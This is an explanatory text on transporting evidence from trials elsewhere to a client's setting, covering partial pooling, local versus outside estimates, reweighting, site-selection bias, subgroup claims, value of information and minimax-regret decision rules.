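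More trials elsewhere reduce the bias an advisor can tolerate in local records, but only up to a point, because they shrink Var(M), not τ². With a standard error of 2, the limit is 5.7 points with one outside trial, 4.1 with five and 3.5 with infinitely many. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, report a similar pattern for policies including microcredit, migration and education. Non-experimental evidence from the right place outperformed an experiment from elsewhere, and this advantage shrank, but did not necessarily reverse, as experiments accumulated.

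One of the earlier paper's examples is class size. In a trial in Tennessee, an extra ten pupils per class lowered test scores by the equivalent of 0.27 standard deviations. An experiment in India implied a rise of 0.064, and an ordinary regression on Indian data gave a rise of 0.027. If the Indian experiment was right, an official in India would have been wrong by about 0.04 using the local regression and by about 0.33 using the Tennessee trial. However, the Indian experiment's result was not statistically significant, so it is an unreliable benchmark. Local data also did better in the paper's four other comparisons, but Pritchett and Sandefur had very few estimates and call the exercise illustrative.

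### Migrants' wages and private schools

Pritchett (2023), in *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice*, repeats the comparison with many more countries and explains it with an example about trousers. Suppose someone is choosing trousers for a group of men who tend to exaggerate their height. They could give every man the size that fits the average man, believe the height each man claims, or subtract the average exaggeration from each claim. American men's heights have a standard deviation of about 3 inches, so if most men exaggerate by only an inch or two, believing them works better than giving everyone the same size.

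Pritchett tests the three corresponding methods on two questions. For 42 countries, the first question is how many times as much a worker with little schooling would earn in the United States as at home. For 29 countries, the second is how much better pupils do in mathematics at private schools than at public ones, in standard deviations. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that counts large misses heavily.

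| Prediction for each country | Wage ratio, 42 countries | Private schooling, 29 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect across countries | 3.26 | 0.24 |
| Country's own regression | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Country's own regression, minus average bias | 1.48 | 0.10 |

The variation between countries explains the wage result. The wage ratio averaged 4.87 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so a single average fits many countries badly, while the average bias of the local regressions was only 0.84. For private schooling, the average bias was 0.15 and the standard deviation of the effects was 0.24, so the two methods performed more similarly. Without Morocco, where private schools had an exceptionally large effect, the local regressions did slightly worse than the average. Subtracting the average bias from the local estimates worked best for both questions.

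Pritchett also argues on logical grounds against applying one average everywhere. A local regression estimate equals the true effect plus the bias, so if estimates vary widely between countries, the effects, the biases or both must vary. Someone who applies the average effect to every country assumes that only the biases vary, which can have strange implications. In the Dominican Republic, the regression gave a wage ratio of 2.08. If the true ratio were 4.87, the bias would be −2.79, which would mean that migrants had far less earning ability than similar people who stayed behind. The average implies some negative bias in 22 of the 42 countries, although migrants generally look more capable than non-migrants on the traits that surveys record.

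### How reliable are these comparisons?

Meager mainly objects that the 2015 paper analysed each microcredit trial separately before comparing the results. The differences between trials therefore included sampling noise, which made the outside evidence seem less informative than it was. This mistake would matter little for coaching, where using the raw variance of the estimates, 20.5, instead of τ² would raise the tolerable bias from 4.1 to 4.5 points. It matters more for microcredit because noise made up a much larger share of the variation.

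Pritchett and Sandefur also calculated the local regressions from the same data as the trials. A chance error in one country's data could therefore push its regression and its trial result in the same direction, making the regression look more accurate than it was. Even so, the microcredit results were mixed. By Pritchett's account, local regressions always predicted profits better than the average did, but the average predicted consumption slightly better once it included all the trials. Pritchett still counts microcredit as a win for local data in his overall score of three to nil.

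The 2023 paper does not correct for sampling noise either, but its data partly answer Meager's objection. Among the 29 countries with the necessary data, workers from less productive economies gained more by moving to the United States. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, so much of the variation in wage gains is probably real. The evidence for schools is weaker. Private schools had a larger advantage where public-school pupils scored badly, but chance errors in the public-school scores would produce some of that pattern even if the true advantage were the same everywhere.

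A more serious problem is how Pritchett measured the true effects. Nobody has run an experiment on migration in all 42 countries, so Pritchett calculated each country's effect from its own non-experimental data, using a method by the economist Emily Oster:

effect = b − δ × (b<sub>0</sub> − b) × (R²<sub>max</sub> − R²) / (R² − R²<sub>0</sub>)

Here b<sub>0</sub> is the raw difference between migrants and non-migrants, and b is the difference after adjusting for recorded traits. R²<sub>0</sub> and R² are the shares of variation in the outcome that the two regressions explain, and R²<sub>max</sub> is the share that a regression with every relevant trait would explain. The idea is that if adjusting for recorded traits reduced the estimate, adjusting for unrecorded ones would probably reduce it further. Pritchett assumes that δ is 1, meaning unrecorded traits influence who migrates as much as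 recorded ones do, and that R²<sub>max</sub> is 1.3 times R².

Each "true" effect is therefore the local regression estimate with an adjustment, and the local method's error of 1.70 is the typical size of that adjustment. Any flaw in a country's data that the adjustment misses affects both the prediction and the "true" effect used to judge it, which favours local data. The result also depends on δ. If δ were 2, every adjustment would double, and the local method's error would be 3.40. Pritchett's summary figures imply that the average's error would be about 3.6, so local data would keep only a small advantage.

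Pritchett defends these assumptions as cautious. When Oster compared the method with more reliable ones, such as randomised trials, these values of δ and R²<sub>max</sub> tended to give effects that were too small. If the same is true here, the local regressions are less biased than Pritchett assumed, and local data deserve more trust. A visa lottery in New Zealand offers one independent check, though for a different destination. Because chance decided which Tongan applicants could come to work, researchers could measure the gain directly. They found a wage ratio of 3.63, compared with 4.83 from a regression. The regression's bias of 1.2 is larger than Pritchett's average of 0.84, but well below the standard deviation of 3.3 between countries.

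The advantage of local data also differs in size between papers. *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (Pritchett, 2021) reported that, for private schooling, relying on rigorous evidence from elsewhere produced three times the error of local regressions. In the 2023 paper, the error was only about a third larger. The case for preferring local data is therefore much stronger for migrants' wages than for schools, and neither result gives a general rule for other programmes.

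### Combining weak local data with outside trials

An advisor can use both local and outside evidence, although these comparisons force a choice between them. Pritchett argues that decision-makers should try to account for all the evidence, including rigorous studies. But Pritchett is sceptical of simply averaging local and outside estimates, because neither the local regression nor the weight given to it would be rigorous.

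Partial pooling addresses part of this criticism, because the weight can be based on estimates of the size of each kind of error. The advisor first subtracts the expected bias from the local estimate, then adds the variance of the bias across settings to SE² in the formula for w.

Suppose the sixth firm has no trial, but its records suggest that coached managers' teams produce 9 percent more, with a standard error of 2. Suppose also that at other firms with both records and a trial, the records overstated the effect by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The corrected local estimate is 6 percent, with a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. The average then gets a weight of 8 / (8 + 16.5), or about 33 percent, and the combined estimate is 5.3 percent.

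Pritchett points out that almost any trial can supply an estimate of bias if its researchers also calculate what an ordinary comparison would have shown, as those studying the Tongan lottery did. But bias also varies between settings. In Pritchett's data, it tended to be larger for migrants from more distant countries, perhaps because only people who expect a large gain will pay for a long and expensive move. If no firm had ever compared its coaching records with a trial, the correction of 3 points would be a guess. A correction of 8 points would lower the combined estimate for the sixth firm from 5.3 to 2.0 percent.

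## What can be said when no study has been done in the client's setting?

If the sixth firm has never coached a manager, it has no trial or records of its own. The advisor has only the five trials from other firms and a description of the client. The advisor could quote the average of 4 percent with its wide prediction interval. To do better, it has to work out how the client differs from the five firms and whether those differences change the effect of coaching.

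### Different people or a different setting

Egami and Hartman distinguish X-validity, which concerns differences in who takes part, from C-validity, which concerns differences in context. In practice, the distinction depends on whether a feature varied within the trial. If firm A coached both new and experienced managers, a client with a different mix of the two raises a problem of X-validity. If every manager at firm A could rearrange the team's work and the client forbids this, the problem is one of C-validity, because nobody in the trial worked under the client's rule. Staff turnover is part of the context if it is low throughout firm A, but not if the trial included departments with low turnover and others with high turnover.

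Researchers deal with differences in people by reweighting. Suppose firm A's average gain of 8 percent conceals a large gain for new managers' teams and a small one for experienced managers' teams:

| Managers | Effect on output | Share at firm A | Share at the client | Weight on each manager's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | +10% | 75% | 25% | 1/3 |
| Experienced | +2% | 25% | 75% | 3 |

With the client's shares, the predicted effect is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 percent, half of what firm A found. This prediction is less precise than firm A's result because it rests mostly on the quarter of firm A's managers who were experienced. If results were equally noisy for both kinds of manager, the standard error rises from 2 to about 3.1. If firm A had coached no experienced managers, its results could not be reweighted to match the client's shares.

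Reweighting assumes that an experienced manager at the client would respond as an experienced manager at firm A did. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) explains that when sites differ in more than their mix of recorded traits, reweighting alone cannot recover the effect. In the example, firm A's managers were free to rearrange work and the client's are not, and no set of weights can correct for that difference. The 4 percent would then be the effect of coaching the client's mix of managers under firm A's rules.

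This assumption can fail even in favourable conditions. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) reanalysed a project in which 25 laboratories repeated experiments on the same 10 hypotheses. The organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original findings to hold. Predicting one site's result from another's by reweighting participants still gave large errors, and the confidence intervals missed the true value too often. The assumption may have been wrong, or extreme weights may have made the estimates unstable.

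Researchers can measure how much context matters when they have results from many sites. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) used census data to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times. Whether a family's first two children are the same sex is random, and parents with two boys or two girls are usually more likely to have a third child. Facts about the country and year reduced prediction errors more than facts about individual mothers.

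A summary of an earlier stage of the project, published by the research centre IGC, reports that the effect ranged from slightly below zero to a rise of 15 percentage points in the chance of a third child. Predicting the effect in one country from another that differed by one standard deviation in education or income per person gave an error of about 5 percentage points, roughly the size of the average effect. Geographical distance made little difference. As cases accumulated, predictions from the most similar earlier case became accurate, but predictions from all earlier cases together did not.

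That is good evidence for context-specific estimates, but it comes from a "treatment" that is identical everywhere and has been replicated over 100 times. Few programmes a client asks about will have been replicated more than a handful of times.

### What a handful of sites can identify

Boyarsky and colleagues show what goes wrong with a handful. In their simplest example, two features of a site change the effect:

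effect = τ<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub>

τ<sub>0</sub> is the effect at a baseline site, c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> measure how far another site is from the baseline on each feature, and θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the changes in the effect for each step. Suppose researchers have studied the baseline site and one other, which is a step higher on both features and has an effect 1.2 larger. They then know that θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> = 1.2, but larger trials at these two sites would never reveal how to divide the 1.2 between the features.

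This does not matter for a client two steps higher on both features, for whom the effect is 2.4 above the baseline. For a client one step higher on the first feature only, the effect is θ<sub>1</sub> above the baseline, and θ<sub>1</sub> could be anything. An advisor could narrow the range by assuming a cap, for example that neither feature changes the effect by more than 1 per step. θ<sub>1</sub> must then lie between 0.2 and 1, since any lower value would push θ<sub>2</sub> above the cap. A cap of 0.8 gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8. A cap of 0.5 contradicts the evidence, because one step on both features could then add at most 1, while the evidence implies 1.2.

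The client further from the studied sites is easier to advise, so general resemblance is a poor guide to whether evidence applies. However, the exact answer for the distant client also depends on the effect changing in a straight line, and data from two sites are not enough to confirm this.

Each additional site adds one comparison between sites. The microcredit application has six source countries, which give at most five comparisons, but its model has nine site-level terms: how lenders promoted the loans, the interest rate, the loan size, the square of each, and the three pairwise interactions. The data therefore cannot determine at least four combinations of these terms, however many households each trial enrolled.

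Boyarsky and colleagues hid one country's results at a time and used the other six to try to bound the effect of credit on household revenues there. They added three restrictions in turn. The first capped the size of every term. The second assumed that a higher interest rate does not make credit more beneficial. The third, called effect hierarchy, required each squared feature or pairing of features to matter no more than any single feature on its own.

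| | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the country's difference from the other six that their comparisons do not cover | 46% | 89% |
| Bounds under all three restrictions (revenue units) | 37 to 127 | −1,653 to 4,763 |
| Estimate from the hidden trial | 79.8 | 80.9 |

Under the first two restrictions, the effect could still be positive or negative in either country. The third narrowed the remaining range of possible effects by 98 percent for Bosnia and 1 percent for Morocco.

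The positive answer for Bosnia depends more on a strong assumption than on the trials. The bounds are positive and contain the hidden result, but they ignore sampling error. Including it widens the range to about −1,070 to 1,407. In four of seven ways of dividing the data for estimation, no solution satisfied all the restrictions. Leaving out any one of the six source countries made the sign uncertain again, as did using a milder version of effect hierarchy that compared each pairing only with its own two features.

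Morocco's trial found almost the same gain, but an advisor working from the other six countries had no basis for predicting even whether the effect would be positive or negative. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend choosing restrictions before running the analysis, adding them one at a time, and reporting where the conclusion changes. An advisor can do the same in words by telling the client which assumption the advice depends on.

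### How unsupported tailoring arises

The five coaching trials provide four comparisons, but a client's description of itself can contain 15 features, from its industry to its pay scheme. Suppose one feature is staff turnover, which is high at firms C and D and low at the other three. The average effect is 7 percent in the low-turnover firms and −0.5 percent in the high-turnover ones. If the sixth firm has high turnover, an advisor might tell it to decline coaching for that reason.

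Turnover appears to explain almost all the heterogeneity. Once the firms are split by turnover, Q falls from 20.5 to 3.6 on 3 degrees of freedom, which is about what chance within the trials would produce.

Now suppose that all 15 features are irrelevant and that a coin flip decides whether each firm has each one. There are 32 ways to hand out a yes or no to five firms, and two of them separate C and D from A, B and E. A given feature therefore matches the pattern with probability 1/16, and the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is

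1 − (15/16)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 62 percent

If the advisor would have been just as satisfied with a feature that singled out firm D, the chance rises to about 87 percent. Unlike coin flips, real features tend to be correlated. Smaller firms might also have higher turnover and less training, for instance. This correlation reduces the number of independent chances to find a match, but it also means that turnover could be a proxy for something else.

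Tailoring is unsupported when an advisor changes its advice because of a local feature that nobody has shown to matter. This includes changing only the wording, as when an advisor recommends coaching to every client but tells one of them that it is "especially suitable for a firm with your turnover". Clients may find such advice more convincing than the plain average because it appears to take their circumstances into account.

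### Testing a claim about a moderator

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because almost any trial has some subgroup of patients in whom a treatment seems to work unusually well or badly. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a plan for a review of such claims, lists eleven criteria for judging them. A later instrument called ICEMAN condenses the assessment of a randomised trial into five core questions. As *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes, these include whether researchers predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it and whether chance is an unlikely explanation. The turnover claim does badly on most of the main criteria:

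| Criterion | Staff turnover in the coaching trials |
|---|---|
| Researchers named the feature and the direction beforehand | No, the advisor found it after seeing the results |
| They tested only a few features | No, there were 15 candidates |
| The comparison is within trials | No, it compares one group of firms with another |
| An interaction test makes chance unlikely | Yes, the gap is 7.5 points with a standard error of 1.8 |
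| Other studies show the same pattern | Unknown |
| Indirect evidence supports it | Perhaps, if staff leave before they benefit |

The one clear pass, on the interaction test, is misleading. The test gives a probability of about 4 in 100,000 for a gap this large, but that figure assumes someone chose turnover before seeing the results. The test also shows only that C and D did worse than the other three firms, which was obvious from the start, and is not evidence that turnover was the cause.

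Comparisons within trials are more convincing because they hold everything about the firm constant. Suppose high-turnover firms tend to buy a cheaper version of the coaching. Comparing firms would make turnover look like the problem, even if coaching helped stable and unstable teams equally within every firm. Statisticians call this error aggregation bias, and it is common even among specialists. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* cites a review of studies from 2011 to 2014 that pooled individual participants' data. Most of the few that described their methods adequately did not separate differences within trials from differences between them.

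*Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review of mosquito nets treated with two insecticides, applies the criteria to a feature of the setting. The rate of malaria with the new nets was 0.79 times the comparison rate in rural settings (95% interval 0.66 to 0.95) and 0.83 times in mixed settings (0.67 to 1.03). These estimates are nearly identical, and the test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.94. The reviewers gave the claim that the effect differs between settings a very low credibility rating and presented only the overall effect. An advisor who counted significant results would instead report that the nets work in rural areas but not in mixed ones.

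*How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* goes further and would in principle exclude a subgroup result unless it meets three conditions: the trial found a meaningful benefit overall, the feature defining the subgroup was fixed before randomisation, and the interaction test gave a p-value below 0.05, or below 0.15 for a merely plausible difference. The second condition makes sense for turnover, which coaching might itself change. The first seems too strict for organisational programmes. It would rule out Kossek and colleagues' finding about nursing-home staff with relatives to care for, because their trial showed no overall improvement.

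Failing these tests does not show that a feature is irrelevant, and the net reviewers make the same point about ICEMAN. If the turnover explanation has probability p of being right, the expected effect at a high-turnover firm is about 4 − 4.5p percent. This falls below the break-even effect of 1 percent only if p exceeds two-thirds, which is a lot of confidence to place in a pattern found by searching. The advisor can still mention turnover as something to investigate before signing the contract.

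### Reasoning from mechanisms

A client can also investigate why a programme worked elsewhere and whether the same reasons apply locally. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie call the conditions a programme needs to work its support factors. In *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017), Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster of the research centre J-PAL give a procedure for this kind of check. The client first breaks the theory behind the programme into steps and checks whether the local conditions for each step hold. The client then asks how strong the general evidence is for the behaviour involved, and whether local organisations could deliver the programme.

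In a trial in Kenya, researchers showed eighth-grade pupils a ten-minute video and statistics on the higher rates of HIV among older men. Over the next year, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 percent. Rwanda's government wanted to know whether the programme would work there. For it to work for the same reason as in Kenya, relationships between girls and older men had to be common, older men had to have higher rates of HIV than younger men, and girls had to be unaware of this.

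Public data supported the first two conditions. To check the third, a J-PAL team and the Rwanda Biomedical Center spent two weeks asking pupils what they knew, and found that most girls already understood that older men were more likely to be infected. The pupils also greatly overestimated the overall risk, and about 42 percent thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when the true figure was below 2 percent. Accurate statistics might therefore have made unprotected sex with men of any age seem safer. J-PAL advised against the programme based on this simple survey, without a new trial.

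For coaching, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Local fact that would break it |
|---|---|
| Managers attend the sessions | The firm gives them no time away from their usual work |
| Coaching changes how they manage | They already manage in this style |
| They can act on what they learn | Rules forbid them to rearrange their teams' work |
| Their teams stay long enough to benefit | Most staff leave within a few months |

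The last link makes the vague worry about turnover testable. If coaching fails because people leave too soon, teams with a history of losing staff quickly should have gained less than stable teams within each of the five firms. The researchers who ran the trials may already have the data for this within-trial comparison.

Williams (2018) calls a similar procedure mechanism mapping in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, and uses it to adapt programmes as well as to reject them. For example, a firm whose rules stop managers from rearranging work could change the rules for coached managers. Williams points out a trade-off between the strength of evidence from other contexts and what the decision-maker knows about the local one. As the sixth firm redesigns the coaching, the five trials apply less and the firm depends more on its own knowledge.

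The main weakness of such reasoning is that plausible mechanisms are easy to invent. Someone could argue just as well that coaching helps most where turnover is high, because new staff need more guidance. A trial can show that a programme had an effect, but usually not why. Bates and Glennerster admit that they have little evidence on exactly why the Kenyan programme worked, and that it might have worked in Rwanda after all.

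Mechanisms may also depend on the setting. An essay in Boston Review on development research makes this objection, noting that most of the studies it discusses examine individuals or households, although the people around them strongly influence their behavior. A manager might use a new technique in a firm where colleagues use it too and drop it in a firm where nobody else uses it, and no survey of individual managers would reveal this.

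Bates and Glennerster also distinguish a failure to deliver a programme from a failure of the mechanism behind it. In an Indian trial, small rewards for parents who vaccinated their children raised full immunisation to 39 percent, compared with 6 percent in control communities. Bates and Glennerster had considered using food as a similar reward in Sierra Leone. They argue that even if distributing the food proved too difficult, the Indian finding about behaviour could still be true. That is a fair point about the science, but the programme would still not help a client who could not deliver it.

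Checking the links is most useful for ruling programmes out, because one broken link can be enough to predict failure. If all four coaching links hold at the sixth firm, the advisor has reason to expect a gain but still cannot tell whether it will be 2 percent or 7 percent.

### Who agrees to be studied

All these methods start from the settings that researchers have studied, which may be unusual. Site-selection bias arises when a programme's effect in those settings differs systematically from its effect in the places that later want to use it. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured this bias for an energy-saving programme run by the American company Opower. Households received letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, 58 utilities had begun 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6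 million households.

The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7 percent in the first ten trials and 1.26 percent in the next 101. The first ten were large and spread around the country, and would normally count as excellent evidence.

Allcott tested whether data on the households in the first ten trials could have predicted the drop in savings at later sites. Reweighting those households to resemble the later ones gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high. A regression gave a prediction 0.66 points too high, which was worse than making no adjustment. More of the later homes had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings, so the regression adjusted the prediction upward when the true effect had fallen. Across the 101 later sites, the regression's predictions had no positive correlation with the actual results. For a national programme, errors of this size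 would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

The decline over time was partly due to which utilities signed up first. Wealthier and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme early, and their residents responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for proof, and their customers responded less. Utilities also tended to send the letters first to their heaviest users, who had more to save. But the utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline. Correcting for them was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and most programmes have far fewer than that.

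More careful analysis of the original trials would not have revealed the problem. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that each trial can be unbiased for its own site and still be biased for a target population that differs from the studied sites. Partial pooling does not correct this bias either, because early and late adopters are not exchangeable.

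Allcott's results also complicate Pritchett and Sandefur's case for local data. Trials of the energy letters at other utilities predicted the letters' effect at a given utility better than non-experimental estimates from its own customers did. This is probably because the effects varied little between sites, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point.

Selection can be more dangerous when skill matters. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation was fairly effective in the trials and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Some patients at those hospitals might have done better with drugs.

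An advisor should therefore find out why firms A to E agreed to a trial. If they volunteered because their managers were keen on coaching, a less enthusiastic client should expect a smaller gain. The opposite is also possible, since firms that welcome experiments may already have good management and less room to improve. Nobody has measured how large this bias is for coaching. A drop of about a quarter, like Opower's, would reduce the average gain from 4 percent to 3. Coaching would then still be worthwhile for a firm that breaks even at 1 percent, but not for one that breaks even at 3.5.

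## When should different estimates lead to different recommendations?

An advisor can estimate a different effect for every client and still be right to give them all the same advice. The advisor is choosing between options, so the advice should change only when a client's estimate crosses the break-even effect or changes which option is best.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) argues that a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively does not need the exact probability of illness, only whether it is above the threshold at which aggressive treatment becomes the better choice. If the true probability is well above that threshold, even a large overestimate does no harm, and an underestimate does harm only if it falls below the threshold. The resulting loss, called regret, is the difference between the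 expected outcome of the best option and that of the chosen one.

Suppose scheduling software raises output by 3 percent at one firm and 20 percent at another, and costs each firm the equivalent of 1 percent of output. Both firms should buy it, even though the effects are 17 points apart. Suppose another product with the same cost raises output by 0.8 percent at the first firm and 1.3 percent at the second. These effects differ by only half a point, but only the second firm should buy it. The first firm would lose just 0.2 points by buying, and the second would lose 0.3 by declining, so extra research is rarely worth much effort when the gain is this close to the cost.

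A firm that can afford only one programme also has to rank its options. Suppose one programme would raise output by 5 percent at every firm, while coaching, at the same cost, would raise it by 4 percent at one firm and 7 percent at another. Coaching would more than pay for itself at both firms, but only the second firm should choose it.

Medical statisticians make a similar distinction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* explains that in a quantitative interaction, a treatment helps every group but helps some more than others, while in a qualitative interaction, it helps one group and is useless or harmful in another. Costs can turn a quantitative interaction into a qualitative one. If two firms would see effects of 0.5 and 3 percent, and the break-even effect is 1 percent, only the firm with the 3 percent effect should adopt. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*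 warns that common tests for qualitative interactions have little power, so an advisor that finds none in a handful of trials cannot conclude that the same advice suits everyone.

### Adopting, running a pilot or asking a question

The sixth firm, which has no data of its own, can expect coaching to raise output by 4 percent, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The firm breaks even at 1 percent, so adopting it has an expected net gain of 3 points.

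There is still about a 25 percent chance that adopting is a mistake. When it is, the effect falls short of break-even by 2.7 points on average. Perfect knowledge would let the firm avoid that loss, so it is worth 0.25 × 2.7, or about 0.7 points of output. The general formula is

value of perfect knowledge = σ × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)]

where σ is the standard deviation, z is the distance from the expected effect to break-even divided by σ (here 0.66), φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−z) is the area in its tail. The expression in brackets is the unit normal loss integral, which Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

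No pilot or question can be worth more than perfect knowledge. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that information has value only if it changes the decision. A trial at the sixth firm would therefore have value only because it might show that the firm should decline. The table compares this firm with one that breaks even at 5 percent.

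| | Break-even 1% | Break-even 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected net gain from adopting (points) | +3 | −1 |
| Better choice without more information | adopt | decline |
| Chance that this choice is a mistake | 25% | 41% |
| Value of perfect knowledge (points) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Value of a trial with standard error 2 (points) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Value of a trial with standard error 6 (points) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

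Information is worth about twice as much to the second firm because its expected effect is closer to break-even. These values are for each year in which the firm acts on the result. If the first firm runs a trial by coaching half its managers for a year, it gives up an expected 1.5 points that year by not coaching the rest. With a standard error of 2, the trial makes up for this loss only if the decision will stand for at least four years. If the firm instead coaches four-fifths of its managers and randomly chooses who waits, the standard error rises to about 2.5, but the trial makes up for the smaller loss within three years. The second firm would lose an expected half a point by coaching half its managers for a year and could recover that in the following year. These figures exclude the cost of running the trial.

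Asking the client a question takes only one message, much less effort than running a trial. Suppose the advisor suspects that high staff turnover explains the poor results at firms C and D, which averaged −0.5 percent. If the advisor were certain of this explanation, and 40 percent of clients had high turnover, asking about turnover would be worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points, as much as the larger trial.

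But that explanation is far from certain. If the advisor gives it a 50 percent chance of being right, the expected effect at a high-turnover firm is 1.75 percent, which is still above break-even. The advisor would recommend adopting whether the client reports high or low turnover, so asking about turnover has no value on its own. A client that reports high turnover has a stronger reason to run a trial, though, because its expected effect is close to break-even. If the uncertainty is otherwise about the same, knowing the true effect would be worth roughly 1.5 points to that client.

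Some questions are much more useful to answer than others. Jackson and colleagues, for example, model a policy to halve traffic pollution that is worthwhile if it prevents at least 500 strokes a year. Perfect knowledge of everything in the model would be worth the equivalent of 31 strokes prevented. Learning only what share of the pollution comes from transport would be worth 14, while learning only the overall level of pollution would be worth less than one.

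The value of a pilot also depends on how much settings differ, and five trials are too few to measure that well. Across the 95 percent interval for τ², the value of perfect knowledge to the sixth firm runs from about 0.1 to more than 4 points. In a hypothetical example by Jackson and colleagues, with data from six other areas, learning the local figure cut the standard deviation of the predicted health benefit from 669 to 244 strokes when the areas differed widely, and from 247 to 103 when they differed little.

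These calculations assume that the firm cares only about its expected gain. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* proposes a rule for more cautious decision-makers, which subtracts the expected loss from a wrong choice before comparing options. This reduces the sixth firm's net gain from 3 points to 2.3, so the firm should still adopt. A firm that could not survive a bad year would need a stricter rule.

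### Which population is the evidence about?

The calculation for the sixth firm treats it as another draw from the same population as firms A to E, a step Manski objects to. The usual random-effects model assumes that the studies are a random sample from what its inventors, DerSimonian and Laird, called "a population of potential studies". They did not explain what this population is or why its average should matter to a doctor treating patients. For example, one meta-analysis combined ten studies of cancer risk in women with BRCA mutations and called the weighted average a "consensus estimate", although the studies disagreed and covered different populations.

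Manski would instead start with the patients whose treatment the doctor has to decide. Each study, combined with assumptions the doctor finds credible, gives a range of possible values for those patients. The true value must lie in every range, so the doctor keeps only the values that all the ranges share. If three studies imply survival probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1, the combined range is 0.5 to 0.6. The first study has the narrowest range but doesn't affect the result.

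In the coaching example, suppose the effect at the client's firm differs from the effect at each studied firm by at most 7 points. If the five estimates are exact, firm A implies an effect of 1 to 15 percent for the client, and firm D implies −10 to 4 percent. The effect must lie in both ranges, so it is between 1 and 4 percent, and the client would at worst break even. The other three firms' estimates don't narrow the range further. If the limit is 8 points, the range widens to 0 to 5 percent, and the evidence no longer settles the decision. If it is 5 points, the ranges for A and D do not overlap, so a 5-point limit must be too small.

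Other researchers have also begun to estimate effects for a stated population. In *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026) use data on untreated patients to define the population and correct for selective publication. Their estimates for insomnia and type 2 diabetes treatments were materially smaller than the published averages. *Causally-interpretable meta-analysis using aggregate data* (2026) presents a method that needs only published trial summaries, which are often all an advisor has.

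Manski's objection is strongest when an advisor has good reason to think the client differs from the studied firms. Without such a reason, treating the client as another draw from the same population is a reasonable way to express ignorance. Manski's approach also requires someone to judge how far apart two firms' effects could be.

### Minimising the worst regret

When the range includes the break-even effect, the client needs a rule for choosing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) compares two rules that do not require probabilities. Under maximin, the client chooses the option with the best worst outcome, and under minimax regret, the option with the smallest maximum regret.

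Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the effect of coaching could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent and the client breaks even at 1 percent. At worst, adopting coaching leads to a net loss of 1 point, while declining never loses anything, so an advisor using maximin would recommend declining. But declining could mean missing a gain of 4 points, while adopting could lose at most 1, so an advisor using minimax regret would recommend adopting.

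Manski also shows that dividing people between the options can reduce the largest regret further. If the client coaches 80 percent of its managers, its largest regret is 0.8 points, which occurs if the effect is either 0 or 5 percent. The other 20 percent can also serve as a comparison group if the client chooses them at random.

Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, turn these ideas into a rule that also allows for chance error in the studies. A planner has estimates y<sub>k</sub> from several places, each with a known standard error, but none from the place the decision concerns. The planner assumes that the true effects in two places differ by at most C times the distance between the places' recorded features. The rule is to adopt if a weighted average of the estimates,

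w<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>y<sub>K</sub>

is at least the break-even effect. The weights add up to 1, and the planner fixes them without looking at the estimates.

The regret of this rule is the distance between the true effect and break-even, multiplied by the probability that the rule makes the wrong choice. A large effect makes mistakes expensive but rare, and an effect close to break-even makes them common but cheap. The worst case lies in between. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that the largest regret is

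s × η(b/s), where η(a) is the maximum of t × Φ(a − t) over t ≥ 0

Here s is the standard deviation of the weighted average, b is its largest possible bias, and t is the distance from the true effect to break-even in units of s. With no bias, η is about 0.17, so an estimate with a standard deviation of 2 points has a largest regret of about 0.34 points. This occurs when the true effect is 1.5 points from break-even, where the rule gives the wrong recommendation about 23 percent of the time. If the estimate could also be biased by up to 2 points, the largest regret triples to about 1 point.

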